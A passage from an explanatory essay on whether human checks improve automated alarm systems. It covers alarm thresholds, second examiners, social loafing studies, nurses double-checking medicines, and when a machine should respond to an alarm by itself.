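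This was an analysis of a model, so its recommendations depend on how accurately the model describes what operators do. The Berlin experiment in which a less sensitive alarm led to fewer missed faulty containers supports the general idea. Choosing a threshold is difficult in practice because workload changes. A threshold that suits a day shift able to examine 600 flags is too low for a night shift that can examine 100. Operators may also change their strategy once they notice that more of the flags are true.

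A detector that scores each flag avoids some of this difficulty. Staff who examined B's 600 highest-scoring flags would stop about 77 dangerous cases, compared with 11 if they chose at random, and on a quiet day they could continue down the list. Likelihood alarms are a coarser version of this. But the benefit disappears if staff work through the flags in order of arrival, or if the scores separate true flags from false ones poorly.

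### Does a second person help?

Engineers often make machines safer by duplicating parts. If a component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail one time in 100. The same reasoning suggests having two people examine each flag.

Even in theory, the benefit of a second examiner depends on whether dangerous cases are missed mainly because examiners make errors or because nobody examines the flags. Suppose each examiner recognises 90% of the dangerous cases they examine, and either can stop a case. With detector A, one examiner stops 72 dangerous cases, and a second who examines the same flags raises this to about 79. With detector B, most flags go unexamined, and one examiner stops about ten dangerous cases. A second examiner adds only one more by repeating the same 600 examinations, but adds ten by examining 600 different flags.

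The rule for disagreements also matters. If both examiners must agree before stopping a case, adding the second examiner reduces the number of cases detector A's staff stop from 72 to about 65.

People also make the same errors when they see the same misleading evidence. Suppose that half of an examiner's 10% miss rate comes from cases that would fool anyone. Two examiners would then both miss about 5% of dangerous cases, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Better training or more effort won't remove those shared misses, so the second examiner needs different evidence to catch them.

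#### Less effort when somebody else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than on the same task alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for it in a simulated chemical plant in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants did two other tasks while monitoring an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis required opening two sets of data. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result.

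People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. The gap widened during the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less. Between them, partners checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, 13 more than one person working alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

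The pairs did a lot of checking for that uncertain gain. Two people together made about 169 full checks, and about 44 of those repeated a check by the partner. If both had worked independently and as hard as people did alone, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses.

The automatic system in that experiment never failed, so the study measured checks, not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), a later study in which the system did fail, found that people sharing the task each detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and that pairs did no better than single operators. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) also reports that expecting individual feedback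 reduced the loss of effort.

Cymek and colleagues also describe a 2000 study by other researchers, which found that pairs made as many errors as individuals when they worked with an automated aid. They also describe a 2004 theoretical analysis in which Scott Sagan assumed that each added person makes the individuals about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three were still safer than one person, but larger crews eventually became less safe.

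A reliable machine can have an effect similar to that of a human partner. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. In one condition, people worked alone. In the other, a robot appeared to inspect the boards first and marked the defects it found. It was right throughout the first three blocks of pictures, then missed five defects in the last block. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

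Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush. People working after the robot seem to have looked in the right places, but less attentively. In the formula, r stayed the same and h fell. A supervisor who measured only how many boards people inspected, or for how long, would not have noticed the drop.

The human check still reduced the robot's five misses to fewer than two, because people searched every board, including the parts that the robot had not marked. Checking only the marked defects would have left all five misses. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people checked chemical products after a human colleague had checked them. As they learned that the colleague made almost no mistakes, they checked less often and missed more defects.

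All of these direct measurements of loafing come from the Berlin group, mostly with students who had little at stake. Individual feedback is promising, but it is hard to give where true dangers are so rare that a worker might go months without seeing one. Planted test cases could provide more chances to give that feedback.

#### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them, especially to children. This is the best-studied example of a second human check, though it differs from reviewing flags because nobody has picked out suspicious doses first.

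Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, most nurses did the required double-checks, but the second nurse rarely checked independently. More often the check was "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. In conclusions reproduced by the website IVTEAM, the researchers say primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check.

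When nurses did a double-check that the rules didn't require, errors were less likely and less serious. Nurses may check more attentively when they have chosen to. They may also choose to double-check when they have more time or a more experienced colleague nearby, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

A 2019 systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found little good evidence for or against double-checking. According to PSNet's summary, only one high-quality study showed fewer errors with double-checking, and none showed a difference in harm to patients. The US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, agreeing that high-quality studies were lacking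 but arguing that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks selectively. That position is reasonable given the weak evidence, particularly because a study of primed checks, in which the second checker already knows the first's result, can't show that independent checks fail.

The benefit of a double-check may be real but small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is one error prevented for about every 1,160 double-checks. If each took a second nurse two minutes, preventing one error would take about 39 hours of nursing time. That time could be well worth spending on chemotherapy, where a wrong dose can kill, but not on a mild painkiller.

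A second check also takes time that staff may not have. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show that two people independently thought about the dose. Adding a second signature may therefore do little to improve safety, even when the checks are recorded as complete.

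### Should the machine respond by itself?

If people add so little, it may be better to leave them out. Manzey and colleagues argue that when operators cannot verify an alarm and its PPV is above 0.5, it is best to automate the response fully, because operators follow nearly all such alarms anyway. In their first experiment, the few students who used a mixed strategy at a PPV of 0.7 would typically have missed about one in six true alarms, which a machine would have acted on.

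The argument applies to fewer alarms than it may seem to, because a PPV of 0.5 is hard to reach when dangerous cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector with a hit rate of 80% needs a false alarm rate below 0.08% to reach it. Detector A's false alarm rate is six times that. In the experiment, a mediocre detector could reach a PPV above 0.5 only because more than a third of the containers were faulty.

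A PPV of 0.5 is also the right threshold only if responding needlessly and ignoring a true alarm are equally harmful. By the cost rule, if a needless plant shutdown does ten times as much harm as ignoring a true alarm, a machine should shut the plant down only when the PPV is above 0.91. If ignoring a true alarm is much worse than a needless response, as with a fire sprinkler, it makes sense to respond automatically, without human approval, even at a very low PPV.

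If a wrong response would have serious consequences, that is a good reason not to automate the response, but it isn't enough to justify putting a person in charge. Suppose the PPV is 0.7 and the cost rule requires 0.91 for a response. A person who can't verify the alarms should then ignore them all, and a machine can do that just as well. Serious consequences do justify adding a way to verify alarms, such as another sensor or an inspection. They also call for a clear rule for when to respond. The officer on watch on Deepwater Horizon had no such rule when she had to decide whether to shut down the engines.

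The better argument for human judgement is that people often have information the detector lacks. An air traffic controller may know that a pilot has just agreed to turn, and a security analyst may know that a colleague is running a scheduled scan. Neither needs a formal way to verify the alert, so a designer could easily overlook this knowledge and conclude that nobody can check it.

The value of a human check is easy to estimate if the organisation records why people dismiss alarms. Suppose that 70 of 100 alarms are true, and that an operator dismisses 20 of the 30 false ones but also two of the true ones. Compared with a machine that responds to every alarm, the operator prevents 20 needless responses but adds two misses. The check is therefore worth having if a miss is less than ten times as bad as a needless response. If a miss is worse than that, the machine should act without waiting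 for the operator, even though the operator is right about 88 of the alarms and the machine about only 70.

People may also disable an automatic response they no longer support. The crew of Deepwater Horizon bypassed a system that cut the power automatically, and Target's staff turned off the automatic deletion of malicious files. People can tire of false alarms even when a machine handles the response, so false alarms must still be few enough for them to tolerate.

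When a response is easy to reverse, a system can act first and have a person check the case afterwards. A bank might freeze a suspicious payment at once and have an employee release it within the hour if it is harmless. The employee can still use what they know to correct a false alarm, and a late check delays a customer instead of letting a theft go through. For a power cut on a drilling rig or a sharp turn by an aircraft, there may be no harmless way to act first, so the designer has to decide in advance which mistake would be worse.
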